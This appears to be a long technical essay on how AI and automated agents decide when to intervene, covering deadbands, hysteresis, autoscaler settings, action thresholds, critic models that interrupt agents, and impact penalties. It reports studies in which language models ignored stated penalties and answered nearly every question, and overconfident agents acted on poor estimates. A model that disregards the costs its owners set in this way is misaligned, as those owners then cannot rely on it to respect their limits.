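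With c = 6 and q = 1, the best half-width is about 2.4 when deviations grow by themselves, hardly less than under random drift. The agent has to act every 1.8 hours instead of every 6, and the total cost more than doubles, but acting earlier wouldn't help, because a reset costs 6 however large the deviation has become. If larger deviations are harder to correct, so that a correction costs 6 + x², the best half-width is still 2.45 under random drift but falls to about 1.8 when deviations grow by themselves. The case for correcting growing deviations early therefore depends largely on how much harder they become to correct. Lau, Hui and Wan, in *Optimal control of an accelerated drifting process*, also derive a best adjustment level for a process that deteriorates faster as it moves away from its target, so growth alone doesn't make thresholds useless.

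Acting on a fixed schedule is also riskier in processes where deviations grow. Åström and Bernhardsson found that thresholds have the greatest advantage over periodic control in these processes when actions are far apart.

A hard limit near the target is more dangerous for a deadband. The formula assumes that harm rises smoothly, but a server that runs out of memory stops. Suppose the agent has set its threshold at 4.90, the best value for c = 96, and the hard limit is 5. The quantity drifts with variance 1 per hour, and the agent checks every half hour. A deviation just inside the threshold at one check will probably hit the limit before the next. To keep that risk below one in a thousand, the agent has to act at 2.67. If a correction takes another half hour to work, the threshold drops to 1.71. With a hard limit, the threshold depends on how far the quantity can move before the agent can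 stop it, and not on the action cost. Del Castillo and Göb also allow for a maximum time between adjustments, for technical or security reasons, even if the forecast never leaves the band.

A deviation can also be harmful in only one direction. An agent that monitors free disk space needs only a lower limit, because too much space is not a problem. For a company's bank balance, deviations in both directions matter, but not equally. The Miller–Orr model of 1966, which *A Hyperbolic Model of Optimal Cash Balances* (van der Burg, Song and Tippett) calls the seminal work in the field, sets an upper and a lower limit that minimise the expected cost of managing the cash. In an example from the accountancy notes *ACCA FM Syllabus C. Working Capital Management*, by aCOWtancy, the lower limit is 8,000 and the upper limit is 25,303 above it. When the balance reaches either limit, the company returns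 it to 16,434, which is a third of the way up the band rather than halfway, because idle cash loses interest.

The Miller–Orr model and the width formula both assume that the quantity follows a random walk. Van der Burg and colleagues tested this assumption on the cash balances of 100 large American corporations and found that about 60 of them didn't fit. An agent's owner should likewise check the formula's drift against past data before relying on the width.

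### What an LLM agent's actions cost

In Del Castillo and Göb's chipmaking example, each adjustment costs $1,000, which covers restarting the machine (sometimes with test wafers), its idle time and the operator's time. They also mention drug treatment, where the drawbacks of an adjustment include the physical and emotional toll of repeated doses on the patient. In both cases, most of the burden falls on someone or something other than the controller.

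The same is true of an LLM agent that changes a running service. Any patch needs review, can conflict with colleagues' work and risks new faults. Someone must also test and deploy the change, perhaps with some downtime, and whoever later investigates a problem has one more change to rule out. Routine checks should count separately, because the agent runs them whether or not it intervenes.

Suppose that each intervention takes 4 minutes of an engineer's time for testing and deployment and 10 for review. It also has a 2% chance of causing a fault that takes five hours to repair, which adds 6 minutes on average. The action cost c is then 20 minutes. The agent maintains a web page whose load time drifts with a variance of 1 square millisecond per hour. Its owner considers a deviation of 10 milliseconds for a whole day about as bad as losing 12 minutes of an engineer's time, so q is 0.005. The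 formula gives a half-width of 12.4 milliseconds. An agent that checks every half hour would retune the server about once in 310 checks, or every six and a half days.

If the agent counted only its own effort, which is a hundredth of the true cost, it would choose a half-width of 3.9 milliseconds and intervene about every 15 hours. The total cost, including other people's time, would be five times as high as if the agent had counted the true cost.

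Nobody knows these costs exactly, but rough estimates are often good enough. Del Castillo and Göb observe that the total cost hardly changes near the best width. In the simple model here, misestimating the action cost by a factor of two in either direction raises the total by only 6%, and a factor of four raises it by 25%. Leaving the reviewer's time out of the estimate is a much bigger mistake than misjudging how long the review will take.

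An owner who can't estimate the costs can instead compare the results of different adjustment schedules. *Choice of Repeated and Bounded Adjustment Schemes* (Luceno, Puig-Pey and Gonzalez, 1996) suggests comparing options by how far the process strays, how often someone has to check it, and how long it runs between adjustments. For the web page, one change a day would keep the typical deviation at 2 milliseconds, one a week at about 5, and one a month at about 11. Most owners could pick from that list without thinking about q. Choosing the weekly option implicitly puts the cost of each intervention at about 24 minutes, if the earlier figure for the harm of a slow page is right. If that seems far too high or low, the owner can choose again.

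Another option is to set how often the agent acts. A second version of Nishida and Okano's controller holds the average rate of action at a set figure while keeping deviations as small as it can. For an LLM agent, a maximum would be safer than a fixed rate, because an agent that must make a certain number of changes will eventually make unnecessary ones. Even a maximum should have an exception for emergencies, such as a server that is about to run out of memory.

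## Hysteresis: separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Hysteresis uses one threshold to start an action and another to stop or reverse it, so that undoing a decision takes more evidence than keeping it. A deadband determines when an agent should leave a deviation alone, but not how readily it should undo its last decision. An agent with only a deadband might add a server at noon, remove it at 12:10 and add it again at 12:20. Each deviation may be large enough to justify a change, but most of the work is wasted.

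Two thermostats show the difference. One controls both heating and cooling, and keeps both off in a deadband from 19 to 22 °C. At 20 °C it does nothing, whatever happened earlier. The other controls only heating, which it turns on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. The thermometer alone is enough to predict what the first thermostat will do, but for the second one also needs to know its last decision. (The rule with outer limits that trigger a correction and inner limits that end it becomes hysteresis too, if the correction takes time.)

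### A reading that hovers at the threshold

Suppose an agent measures the response time of a website's main database once a minute. It sends queries to a backup database when the reading is above 200 milliseconds, and back to the main one when the reading is below 200. If the true response time is exactly 200 milliseconds and each reading contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, half the readings trigger a switch, whichever database is in use, so the agent switches about 30 times an hour.

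Better measurement helps less than one might expect. An average of ten readings is about three times as precise as a single reading, but it is still equally likely to fall on either side of 200, so an agent that decided on a new average every ten minutes would switch three times an hour.

With separate thresholds, the agent moves to the backup only when a reading is above 220 milliseconds and returns only when one is below 180. Each threshold is two standard deviations from the mean, so in either mode about 2.3% of readings trigger a switch, which gives 1.4 switches an hour.

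The table shows what this costs when the main database really does slow down, to 210 milliseconds, and the queries belong on the backup.

| Move to backup above / return below | Switches per hour at a true 200 ms | Average delay before moving, at a true 210 ms | Long-run share of time on the backup, at a true 210 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 / 200 | 30 | 1.2 minutes | 84% |
| 210 / 190 | 9.5 | 2 minutes | 96% |
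| 220 / 180 | 1.4 | 6.3 minutes | 99% |
| 230 / 170 | 0.08 | 44 minutes | 99.9% |

With a single threshold, the agent responds fastest but soon reverses its decisions, and it spends a sixth of its time on the wrong database. Going from two standard deviations to three removes most of the remaining needless switches but makes the agent seven times slower to respond.

Hysteresis also makes an agent's behaviour depend on past readings. If the noise were tiny and the response time settled at 205 milliseconds, the agent with thresholds at 220 and 180 would stay on whichever database it was already using, perhaps for months. Two identical websites could run on different databases because one of them responded slowly one morning in March. An engineer can't reproduce the agent's decision from today's reading alone, and if the original decision was a mistake, the agent won't reverse it while the response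 time stays between the thresholds.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) proves that hysteresis guarantees a minimum time between switches, equal to the gap between the thresholds divided by the quantity's maximum rate of change. If a room never warms or cools by more than 4 degrees an hour, a thermostat with a 2-degree gap waits at least half an hour between switches. The guarantee holds only when the quantity changes gradually. The noisy database readings can jump across the whole gap in a minute, so hysteresis makes quick reversals rare in that case but not impossible.

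Frequent switching can do damage even if every option is a good one. Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two modes, each stable if left running. Switching between them more often than about once every 1.3 seconds made the system unstable. An agent that always picks whichever mode looks best at the moment can therefore cause a failure that neither mode would have caused alone. With the constants in their simulation, a lag of a tenth of a second raises the calculated minimum safe interval between switches from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds. Reasoning and tool calls add to the lag in an LLM agent, so a slow agent should reverse itself less often than a fast one.

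### Waiting times in a deployed system

An agent can also use time to limit reversals, either by waiting until a condition has persisted before it acts or by pausing after each action. The Kubernetes horizontal autoscaler, which adjusts how many copies of a program are running, uses the first method. Every 15 seconds, by default, it multiplies the number of copies by the ratio of measured load to target load. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies are using 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 75%, so the autoscaler adds ten copies (50 × 90/75 = 60).

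The Kubernetes autoscaler does nothing if the ratio of the current metric to its target is within 10% of 1. Kubernetes calls this tolerance "a form of hysteresis", although the rule is a deadband, because it depends only on the current ratio. The label is partly justified, because the number of running copies still depends on whether traffic has been rising or falling. If 50 copies would exactly meet the target, for example, the autoscaler leaves any number from 46 to 55 in place. It needs no separate memory for this, because the number of running copies already reflects its past decisions.

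The waiting time is a separate setting. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the current documentation, gives a default "stabilization window" of 300 seconds for removing copies and none for adding them. Before it removes any, the autoscaler looks back at every number it has calculated in the past five minutes and uses the highest. One busy reading is enough to keep the extra copies for another five minutes, and about twenty readings in a row have to agree before the count falls. If each were a coin toss, that would happen by chance about once in a million tries. (Real load readings resemble their neighbours, so the true odds are shorter.)

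*KEP-4951* (2024), a Kubernetes design document, says scaling up and scaling down deserve different treatment because copies usually take longer to start than to shut down, and coping with a surge usually matters more than freeing resources. Users had also complained that a 10% tolerance can amount to hundreds of copies in a large deployment. Owners can now set a separate tolerance for each direction, a feature listed as stable from version 1.37. According to the document, tolerances below 10% can make the autoscaler scale up and down as often as every 30 seconds.

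Huawei Cloud's *HPA Scale-in Stabilization Window* describes a similar trade-off in how long an autoscaler waits before removing copies. If the window is too short, the autoscaler repeatedly deletes and recreates copies during brief lulls. If it is too long, the owner pays for unneeded copies.

The autoscaler also fills in missing readings with values that weigh against the proposed change. If the available readings favour removing copies, it treats any copy without a reading as exactly on target. If they favour adding copies, it treats any copy without a reading as idle. If including these values reverses the direction of the change, the autoscaler does nothing.

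### Agents that don't know their last decision

A thermostat stores its last decision in the position of a switch, but an LLM agent that a timer wakes every half hour may have nothing equivalent. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Two thresholds aren't enough for such an agent. If the database responds in 205 milliseconds, which is between the thresholds, the agent should keep the current arrangement, so it has to find out what that is. Sometimes it can check directly, as the autoscaler does when it counts running copies, but a setting doesn't show when or why someone last changed it.

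Language models add some variation of their own because they usually choose words partly at random. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then asked for a final answer. They sometimes hid the model's first answer, and sometimes added advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the published averages imply that it changed roughly 12% of hidden ones, despite having no new information.

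Showing a model its previous decision creates hysteresis, but nobody has chosen how strong it is. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer without any further evidence, and cut how often it gave way to opposing advice from 85% to 39%. Even so, it gave opposing advice about twice the weight that probability theory would justify. These results come from quiz questions and fairly old models, but *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which covers 19 models, also found that models may favour their own earlier choices. A model's own confidence is a doubtful guide to when a reversal is justified, because it reflects commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). It seems safer to keep the thresholds in ordinary code wherever the quantity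 being compared is a number.

The record is easy to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs everything that happened and stores the log outside the model, where a later session can retrieve selected events. For hysteresis, the useful entries are the last decision, the reading that prompted it and the reason. Suppose one session merges two short functions because they overlap, and a week later another session splits them because the merged function is too long. Each edit is defensible, but the second session would have learned that it was undoing a deliberate change if it had checked the codebase's version history.

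*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that an agent should make a decision opposite to its last one only if this improves its objective by at least a threshold h, but acknowledges that the rule's assumptions have not yet been established for AI agents. *Eureka* (2026), which describes an agent system for scientific discovery, applies the same idea to choosing between a generic agent and a specialised one. With a single threshold, small errors in the estimated benefit could make the system alternate between the two, so it uses a higher threshold for adopting the specialised agent than for dropping it. If an estimate is never wrong by more than e, a gap of more than 2e between the thresholds prevents errors alone from causing a switch and then a reversal.

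Limiting how often an agent changes its settings isn't always enough. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) had a small fine-tuned language model repeatedly set priorities for a program learning to share bandwidth among satellite beams. In unfamiliar traffic, the simulated satellite delivered 45 megabits per second, compared with 325 when a small conventional neural network set the priorities. Li attributes the gap to the language model's swings between settings rather than a lack of knowledge. Even carefully tuned priorities delivered only 103 megabits per second when they kept changing, compared with 342 for nearly constant ones. Allowing only one change per 1,000 steps, and making it gradually, produced just 35 megabits per second.

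Li concludes that slowing the changes down doesn't solve the problem. But the learning program needed stable priorities for thousands of steps, so a limit of 1,000 steps may have been too short. A waiting time has to be at least as long as the system takes to recover from the last change.

### Agents with different bands

Two agents can undo each other's work even if neither ever reverses itself. Suppose one agent on a mobile network tries to keep data throughput at 40 megabits per second, give or take 5, and another saves energy by keeping it at 25, give or take 5. Both control how much radio spectrum a cell uses. At 32 megabits per second, the first agent adds spectrum and the second removes it. They conflict because their deadbands, though each is sensible on its own, don't overlap.

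Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, model network agents in just this way, as deadband controllers that take periodic readings. If agents 1 and 2 have targets r₁ and r₂ and tolerances δ₁ and δ₂, their bands overlap exactly when

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

In the example, the targets are 15 apart, but the tolerances add up to only 10. Tolerances of 7.5 each would be just enough for the acceptable ranges to meet, so wider deadbands make agents easier to combine as well as less active.

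For a larger group, it is enough to check that every pair of bands overlaps. In that case, the values shared by the band with the highest lower limit and the band with the lowest upper limit also lie inside every other agent's band. With several measured quantities, each one must pass this check separately.

Zolghadr and colleagues tested the condition in a simulated cell with ten users. A throughput agent and an energy-saving agent, each with a tolerance of 10 megabits per second, took readings and acted every tenth of a second. The researchers moved the agents' targets apart and measured how far throughput strayed outside the two tolerance bands, as a percentage averaged over 100 runs per setting.

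- With targets up to 17 apart, the agents shared control and the average violation stayed below 0.2%.
- Between 18 and 20 apart, the bands still overlapped, but the violation rose to about 5.8%. The agents could choose among only six amounts of spectrum, and none produced a throughput inside the narrow overlap.
- Beyond 20 apart, the bands no longer overlapped. The proposed policy then gave the energy-saving agent priority, and the violation reached about 26% at a separation of 25.

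Giving one agent priority from the start would have avoided the conflict, but it performs worse than shared control when the agents are compatible. In a second test with overlapping bands and 50 users, shared control kept the violation at about 0.2%, compared with about 4% under a fixed priority. With 30 users or fewer, there was too little traffic to reach the shared range, and every policy did badly. Overlapping bands are therefore necessary for the agents to coexist without conflict, but they don't ensure it. The tests covered two simple rule-following agents in one simulated cell, and Zolghadr and colleagues leave the behaviour of incompatible agents without arbitration to future work.

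If each agent remembers only its own decisions, hysteresis doesn't stop agents from undoing each other's changes, because their separate records don't show these as reversals. A shared log would help. Stability is harder to check. Eslami and Yu point out that it can depend on delays and switching rates that different agents control, so no single agent can verify it. They suggest a supervisor or a shared limit on the total amount of change.

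Kubernetes' documentation describes a conflict of this kind that involves no AI. If a program's configuration file specifies a number of copies, Kubernetes resets the count to that number every time someone applies the file, and the autoscaler then changes it again. In effect, the file has a tolerance of zero. The documentation recommends deleting the number from the file so that only the autoscaler sets the count.

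## How likely a problem must be before an agent intervenes

Deadbands and hysteresis both rely on a quantity that the agent can measure. Often the agent has to guess whether there is a problem at all. A failing test may point to a bug or may just be flaky, and the agent can't tell which from one failure. In such cases, the size of the deviation matters less than the probability of a real problem.

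### Four possible outcomes

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz showed how to calculate the probability above which an agent should act. His example was LookOut, an email assistant at Microsoft. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

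The agent can act or not, and the problem can be real or not, which makes four outcomes. For the failing test, they might have these values in minutes of an engineer's time, compared with doing nothing:

| | The bug is real | There is no bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent writes a patch | 90 saved | 30 wasted |
| Agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let B be the gain from a needed intervention, L the loss from a needless one, and p the probability that the problem is real. Acting gains pB − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

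**p > L/(L + B).**

Here the threshold is 30/120, or 25%. An agent that thinks a bug is 30% likely should write the patch, even though most such patches will be unnecessary.

B is the benefit of fixing a real problem minus the downsides of acting. For the misspelled log message, B is negative, so a patch isn't justified even if the agent is certain the message is misspelled.

The threshold also changes with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

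### Interrupting an agent that may be failing

Developers sometimes attach a critic to an agent, which is a second model that monitors the agent's steps and interrupts when it predicts failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to whether to use a critic.

Let p now be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic. The recovery rate r is the fraction of those failures that the interruptions turn into successes. The disruption rate d is the fraction of would-be successes that they turn into failures. The critic changes the success rate by

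p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive when **p > d/(r + d)**.

If the critic rescues 5% of failures (r = 0.05) and ruins 15% of successes (d = 0.15), the threshold is 0.75, so intervening helps only when the agent fails more than 75% of the time. If the agent fails 20% of the time, the critic rescues 10 of the 200 failures in every 1,000 tasks and ruins 120 of the 800 successes, which lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points.

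This p applies to a whole set of tasks and is not the critic's estimate for a single step. A developer can use the rule to decide whether to switch the critic on at all.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at the benchmarks HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, which consists of research and tool-use tasks. They attached the critic to three agents. When it estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context, up to three times per task. They tried both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence. They also tested the critic on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that was not used in its training.

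| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (range over four versions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
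| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, where the agents usually succeed, even the best version of the critic either left the success rate unchanged or lowered it, by as much as 26 points. On ALFWorld, where they nearly always fail, the largest gain was 2.8 points. A high failure rate didn't guarantee that the critic would help, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and still did worse with it.

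Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic. Their own 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld gave a failure rate of 89%, r of about 12% and d of about 56%. The failure rate was only slightly above the resulting threshold of 82%, but the pilot correctly predicted that the critic would help. Only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in a typical run without the critic, so the estimate of d depends on very few cases. A pilot on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to another.

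### Why an accurate detector can do harm

The critic was very accurate by the usual measure. Given one step from a failing attempt and one from a successful attempt, it rated the step from the failing attempt as riskier 94% of the time. But it had learned to predict failure, which is different from predicting whether an interruption will help.

Even perfect predictions would have helped little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that interrupting only the attempts that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 points. The interruptions would therefore rescue fewer than one in five of the failures.

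A critic that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound steps, and the alarms are independent, more than half of flawless 15-step attempts will trigger at least one false alarm.

False alarms were harmful because the agents acted on them. When asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, Qwen identified the answer immediately. The critic interrupted, Qwen began a search, the search led to another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

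Adjusting the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. The best setting for Qwen on HotPotQA gave 54% success, below the 57% without a critic. The original setting gave 51%, hardly better than the 49% from interrupting equally often at random.

All the harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting so early. That advice may not suit every task. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 4.3% with a version of the critic that undid only later actions, compared with 5.8% without a critic.

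Running the agent twice and keeping the better result would have raised its HotPotQA score by 7 to 11 points, assuming a perfect judge chose between them. This works for answering questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's files.

### Looking again, asking and waiting

An agent that is unsure whether a problem is real can check before acting, for example by rerunning a failing test. A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real bug, a real bug always makes the test fail, and a flaky test fails one time in five without a bug. Patching at once gains 6 minutes on average. Rerunning the test and patching only if it fails again gains nearly 23 minutes on average, minus the time the rerun takes. A second failure raises the probability of a bug from 30% to 68%, and a pass rules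 a bug out.

For an LLM agent, even a harmless look can have side effects, because the result goes into the text from which it chooses its next action. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, paused an agent partway through ALFWorld tasks and continued from exactly the same point in two ways, with and without a second look at its surroundings. In 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed, the extra look made it fail six, although its original information was correct. Across all 106 tasks, the results were:

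| Agent's information | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2 | 6 |
| Two steps out of date | 17 | 10 |

A second look seems useful mainly when there is some reason to doubt the first. Even then it caused ten failures, and the overall gain was small enough to be due to chance. (Xiao and colleagues also used such pairs to train a controller that decides when to look.)

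The agent can also ask the owner. If a question takes 5 minutes of the owner's time and always gets the right answer, asking gains 90p − 5 minutes on average in the bug example. The single threshold of 25% then becomes two. The agent should ignore the failure if a bug is less than about 6% likely, write the patch if it is more than about 83% likely, and ask in between. If the owner is busy and an interruption takes up more than 22.5 minutes of their time, asking is never the best choice.

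LookOut used two thresholds of this kind, and users could set them directly. It could also do less when it had too little information, so if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It also delayed its offers of help, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting.

Waiting can work because many problems go away without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from 725 of the 1,403 errors they made in web and desktop tasks. In the desktop tasks, agents recovered from 55% of errors, and half of those recoveries took no more than two steps. This implies that the chance of recovery drops below 40% once an error has lasted longer than two steps. A short wait therefore helps separate the errors that need attention from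 the rest. But some recoveries took as many as 78 steps, and the study didn't test interventions, so it can't show whether immediate help would have been better.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Waiting is most valuable when an action is irreversible and better information is coming. For example, an agent that manages a company's storage might find an old dataset that nobody seems to use. Keeping it for another year would cost $20 a month, or $240 in total. There is a 10% chance that someone needs it, and losing it would then cost $2,000. Deleting it saves $240 and has an expected cost of $200, so the simple calculation favours deletion by $40.

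However, the dataset's creator returns from leave in a month and will know whether anyone needs it. If the agent waits, it pays $20 for the month and then has a 90% chance of deleting the data and saving the remaining $220. The expected gain is $198, almost five times the gain from deleting now.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974, in connection with building on wild land. In a later paper, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in a model with two periods. The option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives, is

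E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts. The second is the result of choosing now, on averages alone. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. For the dataset it is $198 − $20 = $178, far more than the $20 that the delay costs.

An agent that can wait should delete the data at once only if the chance that someone needs it is below about 1.1%, compared with 12% if the agent cannot wait.

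Waiting is no use if nobody will ever learn more. It also gains little if the agent can easily undo the action, for instance by restoring the data from a backup. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 argument assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Sometimes only an action will reveal the answer. For example, the agent could block access to the dataset for a month to see whether anyone complains, without destroying anything.

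Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two opposing effects. Money spent on reducing pollution cannot be recovered, which favours waiting until the harm is clearer, but damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which favours acting before the evidence is complete.

The first effect can be large. In one version of Pindyck's model, the harm from pollution varies unpredictably over time, and adopting a policy commits society to its whole cost. Assuming the harm has no trend and the discount rate is 4%, society should wait until the harm is twice the level at which the policy would break even if the harm's yearly fluctuations have a standard deviation of 20%. If the standard deviation is 40%, society should wait until the harm is nearly four times that level.

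An agent that monitors logins may see an employee's account in use from an unfamiliar country. If the user is an intruder, they could copy the customer records before anyone investigates, and the agent couldn't retrieve them. If the employee is travelling, blocking the account wastes half an hour, and the agent can unblock it later. If a theft would create 200 hours of work, the agent should block the account whenever an intruder is more than about 0.25% likely.

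### Poor probability estimates

The threshold is useful only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that problems it rates as 30% likely turn out to be real about 30% of the time. LLM agents' estimates are often poorly calibrated. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that a small agent's confidence at each step was initially hardly better than chance at predicting whether it would complete the task. On ALFWorld, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate was 42 percentage points before training and less than 12 afterward.

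Larger models don't necessarily solve this. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the estimates. If they are all too high, but mostly higher for real problems than for false alarms, the owner can correct them using past results. If they don't separate real problems from false alarms, no threshold will help, and the agent would do better to use the overall rate for that type of problem, or to ask. Good calibration isn't sufficient. Before any correction, the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested was better calibrated for MiniMax than for the other two agents, yet MiniMax's performance fell the most.

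### Unknown or ignored costs

As with a deadband, an owner who can't put figures on B and L can choose a threshold and see what it implies. A threshold of 75%, for example, implies that a needless intervention is three times as bad as a missed one. Moderate errors in the threshold do limited harm here too, because they change only decisions that were fairly close. If the agent in the bug example used 40% instead of 25%, it would wrongly ignore bugs between 25 and 40% likely, losing an average of no more than 18 minutes on each.

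An agent may also be told the penalty for a mistake and disregard it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 99% when λ is 100. The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty.

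Enforcing the threshold outside the model, based on the model's stated confidence, improved the results. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Never answering would have scored zero, so the model's stated confidence was still too high. The experiment used quiz questions, and newer models may respond better to penalties, but the result is another reason to keep thresholds in ordinary code.

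If a model isn't given a confidence threshold for acting, it may apply one of its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B had a threshold of about 39%, above which it answered more often than not. The agent's owner may want a threshold far from this one.

### Decisions that affect one another

Lin and colleagues show that an agent's confidence in each step can be well calibrated without making the whole task predictable. If each of 20 steps is 95% reliable and errors are independent, the agent has a 36% chance of getting through all of them. That chance rises to 95% if the errors always occur together, and falls to zero if no two errors ever occur in the same attempt. An agent therefore can't work out how likely a task is to fail by multiplying its confidence in the steps, and needs records of how whole tasks ended.

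Interventions can also lead to more interventions. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen, 78 reached the limit of three interruptions. The rates r and d include this effect because they compare complete attempts, but a calculation about a single interruption leaves it out.

An agent can also go wrong by reconsidering the same question many times. If it reassesses a doubtful bug report every half hour and patches the code the first time it puts the probability of a real bug above 25%, it is acting on the highest of up to 48 estimates a day, which is probably too high. The agent should change its mind only when it has new evidence, so it again needs a record of what it concluded before.

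Several alarms may share a cause. If one slow database makes ten services respond late, the ten alarms are strongly correlated. That alone doesn't change the threshold for acting on each alarm, because the expected gains and losses can be added together whether or not the alarms are correlated. But if repairing the database would fix all ten services, restarting them as well would disrupt them for no benefit. The agent should therefore look for a common cause before it decides about any single alarm.

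## Impact penalties and goals defined as ranges

Deadbands, hysteresis and probability thresholds add a rule about when the agent should pursue its goal, without changing the goal. AI safety researchers have also tried changing the goal itself so that the agent has a reason to hold back. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score when it changes the world, and a goal defined as a range gives it nothing to gain from further improvement once it is within the range. Both were proposed mainly to prevent drastic behaviour, so it isn't clear that either would stop an agent from making hundreds of trivial corrections.

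### How an impact penalty works

Most work on impact penalties uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers reward the task and easily forget to mention everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly and breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path. To discourage this, the designer subtracts a penalty at every step:

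total reward = r − β·d.

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how much the agent has changed the world relative to some baseline, and β is the weight given to that change. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a moment longer, but still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by the options the agent has lost, which they call relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state y, and 0 if it never can. (In a discounted version, R also shrinks slightly with every step the journey takes.) If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states, then

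d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y.

Suppose a robot moves among five squares in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts 10 states permanently out of reach, so d = 0.5. Breaking both gives d = 0.75. An earlier measure depends only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would incur no further penalty for breaking the other.

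Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, looks at the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

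and the agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

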